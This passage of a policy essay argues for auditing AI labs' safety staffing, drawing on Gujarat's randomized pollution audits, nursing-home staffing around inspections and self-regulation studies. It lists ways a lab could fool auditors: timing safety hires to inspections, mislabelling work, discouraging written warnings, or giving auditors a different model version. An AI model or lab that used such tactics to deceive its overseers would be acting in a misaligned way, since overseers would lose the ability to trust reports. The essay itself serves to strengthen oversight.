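Gujarat's regulator approved the changes in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the research. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither officials nor auditors can influence the choice. Duflo and colleagues warn that the effects could fade over time, for example if the people doing the rechecks began to collude with the auditors.

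An AI regulator would find two parts of this hard to copy. The engineers in Gujarat could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same method, but regulators have no equally settled way to measure whether a model is deceptive. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the first year, while only a handful of organizations can evaluate the most advanced models. A new auditor would need months to understand how a lab works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in complex settings like this, so a regulator might pick a lab's auditor at random from four or five qualified groups and keep it there for three years.

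### When companies keep their promises

Audits on this scale take a lot of work, and a government might prefer to let labs police themselves. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, examined when promises to self-regulate lead to better compliance. They studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, and looked at whether compliance practices and results improved at those that joined a federal program. The program reduces penalties for companies that report their own violations and commit to policing themselves.

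Facilities were more likely to keep the promise when regulators were watching them and their competitors closely, and when they had made it without an explicit threat of penalties. Facilities with a poor record were much less likely to keep it. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

The facilities chose whether to join, so some of the difference may come from the kind of company that volunteers. Still, the pattern is a problem for a staffing ratio, because the labs it is meant to change are those with the fewest safety staff, and they would be hiring under legal threat. They would probably need much closer supervision than a lab that had chosen to build a large safety team.

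### Staffing up for the inspector

Close supervision works less well if a company knows when the inspector is coming. American nursing homes used to report their own staffing for a short period around their annual inspection. Since 2017 they have had to submit daily figures taken from payroll. The records contain an identifier for each employee, the type of job, whether the person is salaried or on contract, and the hours worked, according to *Staffing Patterns in US Nursing Homes During COVID-19 Outbreaks*.

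*Daily Nursing Home Staffing Levels Highly Variable, Often Below CMS Expectations* (Geng, Stevenson and Grabowski, 2019) examined the first year of these records and found that staffing was lower than homes had been reporting. Staffing also rose around inspections and fell afterwards, as Grabowski explained in VUMC News' *New data reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes* (2019). KFF Health News' *'Like A Ghost Town'* found large shortfalls at weekends. On the worst-staffed days at an average home, each worker cared for nearly twice as many residents as on the best-staffed days.

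The increase in staffing during an inspection can be fairly small. Huang and Hirth put it at 6.3% in Oklahoma's nursing homes between 2007 and 2012. But *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* (Chen and Dillender, 2025) found that homes also brought in better-qualified staff, admitted fewer residents and temporarily discharged more, so the inspector saw a less crowded home than usual.

Homes can do this even though inspections are usually unannounced, because the timing follows a pattern. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2026) found that homes reduced their effort after an inspection and increased it as the next one approached. Residents' survival followed the same pattern. The paper estimates that making the timing unpredictable would increase effort by about as much as 10% more inspections. The gain would be useful but not large, and it would cost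 very little.

An AI lab that expected an audit every December could temporarily move engineers into safety jobs. Suppose it has 1,000 employees, with 60 in safety roles for the first ten months of the year and 100 for the last two. An auditor who counted them on December 31 would find 10% of staff in safety roles. Payroll data for the full year would show an average of 6.7%.

Payroll data have other advantages over a lab's own report. They cover every day and let an auditor follow one person from job to job. They are harder to fake because a lab that invented an employee would also have to invent matching wages and tax payments.

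Companies can still adapt to whatever the data measure. In 2018 the government began giving its lowest staffing rating to nursing homes that reported at least seven days in a quarter with no registered nurse. Afterward, 27% fewer homes reported days without one, according to the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG). But 7% more homes reported days with a nurse on duty for less than the required eight hours. Some homes may have brought in a nurse just long enough to avoid the penalty.

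*Invisible staffing churn in nursing homes* reports that official turnover figures based on payroll data miss a growing number of short-term workers. An AI lab could replace many of its safety researchers every few months and still keep the same staffing ratio. Payroll data also can't show what work anyone did.

### Power's objection to audits

Auditors usually find out what people did by reading their records, and the accounting scholar Michael Power sees this as a weakness. In *The Audit Society* (1997), he argued that auditors often check an organization's system for monitoring its own work because the work itself is too technical or too extensive for them to judge. The organization responds by producing whatever the auditors can inspect. When something goes wrong anyway, the usual response is more auditing, and few people ask whether the earlier audits achieved anything.

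A researcher at an AI lab who notices a strange test result might spend the afternoon documenting earlier tests instead of investigating it. Over time, the safety team might choose projects that are easy to document, much as standard procedures prevailed in the study of British finance that Power worked on.

Auditors can check whether the work is real by repeating some of it. Under the old system, Gujarat's factories had a complete paper trail, but much of it was false. Engineers doing rechecks took new measurements at the plant, which gave auditors a reason to report the truth. An audit can also limit extra paperwork by using records a lab already keeps, such as payroll, computing logs and emails about launches.

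That doesn't fully answer the objection, because an auditor can rerun a safety test but can't so easily tell whether the team should have run a different one. To judge that, the auditor will still depend on people's written reasons and on expert opinion.

### What a staffing audit would examine

An audit of an AI lab's safety staff could use six kinds of evidence. A lab could distort any one of them, but it would struggle to distort all six consistently.

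| Evidence | What it can reveal | How a lab could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll and time records | Who counts as safety staff, for how long, and who manages them | Log product work as safety work |
| Budgets and computing power | Whether staff can afford the tests they propose | Approve chips too late to be useful, or discourage requests |
| Dated safety advice and the decision that followed | Whether advice came in time and changed anything | Record trivial advice that managers already meant to follow |
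| Overruled warnings | Who refused, why, and what happened next | Keep warnings out of writing |
| Confidential interviews | Fear of retaliation, late access to models, missing records | Coach staff, or try to work out who complained |
| Repeat tests of a sample of findings | Whether the team's results were right | Give the auditor a different version of the model |

The auditor should start with the lab's decisions. If a lab made 20 releases in a year, the auditor could pick five at random after the year ended and collect the launch plans, test logs and messages for each. To deceive the auditor, the lab would have to keep misleading records for all 20, since it couldn't know which five would be picked. It would also have to create those records at the time of each release, because the auditor would take the files directly from the lab's systems with their original dates.

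Suppose the records show that safety staff asked for 12 changes across the five releases and got nine. The auditor then compares drafts of the launch plans and finds that product teams had already scheduled four of the nine. Three more only changed the wording of a public report. The remaining two, a delayed feature and a new filter, are the evidence of real safety work. The Justice Department asks companies for similar evidence when it judges their compliance programs.

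A lab may have no overruled warnings because its managers listen or because its staff have stopped objecting, and probably only interviews can show which. The auditor should choose interviewees from the payroll list, without the lab's help, and include people who left during the year. At a lab with three safety staff, executives could easily guess who had complained, so the auditor might have to report a concern without saying whether it came from an interview or a document.

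For the repeat tests, the lab would have to keep a copy of each model version its staff tested, along with the tools the model had at the time. The sample should include tests in which the staff found no danger, because Gujarat's auditors mostly lied by reporting that a plant was within the limit, and a safety team under pressure would probably also err toward reporting no danger.

Suppose a team reports 100 results in a year and the auditor repeats 20 at random. If ten of the 100 are wrong, the auditor has about a 90% chance of picking at least one. If only two are wrong, the chance is about 36%. Sampling therefore usually catches a careless team but is likely to miss a single false result about a very dangerous model, so the auditor should repeat every test that decided whether such a model could be released.

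The lab's internal auditors could do much of this throughout the year. They already have access to confidential research, and they can ask about a decision while people still remember it. But senior managers can compromise their independence or, as TD Bank's did for years, fail to act on what they find. An outside auditor could redo a random fifth of the internal auditors' checks and report any differences to the regulator, much as the engineers in Gujarat did with pollution auditors.

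### Who picks and pays the auditor

Several 2026 proposals would have outsiders check AI labs, though mostly by examining models and safety plans. The proposals differ a good deal in how much control they leave to the lab.

OpenAI's federal blueprint, published in June, would have each large lab hire its own independent auditor every year, which is close to the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The audit would cover the lab's internal controls and governance, so it could include the work of safety staff. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that the audit would test whether the lab follows its own framework, not whether its public reports are complete. The blueprint also calls for a government evaluation before release, but the evaluator couldn't block the release, and the lab could go ahead if the evaluation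 missed its deadline.

Anthropic published a stricter framework eight days later. It would let the government block or delay a dangerous model and require labs to have at least one qualified outside evaluator review their test results, Quartz reported. That addresses the weak penalty in OpenAI's version, but a lab would apparently still choose its evaluator and would probably prefer one that had been easy on other labs.

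Amodei's later proposal to embed outside evaluators in every leading lab is better suited to checking safety staff. A lab can make its safety work look good for a week-long visit, but that would be much harder with an evaluator there every day. However, as long as such arrangements are voluntary, as OpenAI's is, a lab can decide whom to invite and when they leave. Employees also need to know what they may tell the evaluators, as the dispute over Korbak's contacts with METR showed. A law could guarantee evaluators access and let a public body choose them.

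Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning their own standards body, without government oversight, and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It might agree on common tests faster than Congress could. But Short and Toffel found that companies kept their promises best when regulators were watching the whole industry, and this body's members would face that scrutiny only if a separate law required it.

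In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Mark proposes an industry body supervised by a government agency, modeled on FINRA, which polices American brokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission. Each lab would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors approved by the agency. The labs would fund the body, which could then pay market salaries. Employees on loan from the labs would help write the audit rules. Mark admits that the industry might capture such a body but replies that AI companies already influence policy through private lobbying. Lending employees seems the riskiest part, because they would help write audit rules for the companies they were about to rejoin.

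Under the draft SAFE AI Act, the evaluators inside the labs would work for the federal government, so a lab would neither choose nor pay them. Khan argues that with only about five frontier labs, government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private auditing industry from nothing. But the government doesn't yet have the methods, model access or specialists it would need.

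The Gujarat results support combining these ideas. Labs would pay a compulsory fee into a common fund, and a public body would assign auditors at a fixed price and recheck some of their work. The auditors could come from private groups such as METR, so the government would need to hire only enough specialists to do the rechecks, instead of hundreds.

### What happens when a lab fails

An audit also needs a penalty large enough to make cheating unprofitable. Suppose a lab saves $50 million a year by leaving 100 safety posts empty, at $500,000 each, and an auditor would catch it half the time. The fine would have to exceed $100 million for the lab to expect a loss. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would make almost no difference. Anthropic's framework would tie penalties to a company's global revenue, and a fine of 1% of revenue would be enough for any lab that takes in more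 than $10 billion a year.

The penalty should rise gradually with the size of the failure. The nursing homes that brought in a nurse for part of a day were responding to a rule that punished a day with no nurse much more than a day with too little nursing. A lab could instead pay a set amount per day for each safety post it left empty. False records deserve a much larger fine because they make the rest of the audit less useful.

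Regulators should be careful about punishing labs for overruling a warning. Managers will sometimes be right to overrule one, and if each written warning could lead to a fine, they would press staff to stop writing them. It would be safer to penalize a lab for failing to record a warning or for retaliating against the person who gave it, and to use the warnings as evidence if an accident follows.

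The most serious penalty would be to stop a lab from releasing new models until it passed another audit. Executives would care about that more than most fines, but a regulator might hesitate to use it over a staffing failure when no one had been hurt. In the year before the Gujarat experiment, by contrast, the regulator there cut off the utilities of about 10% of the plants that later submitted audits, so their managers had good reason to worry about what an honest auditor would report.
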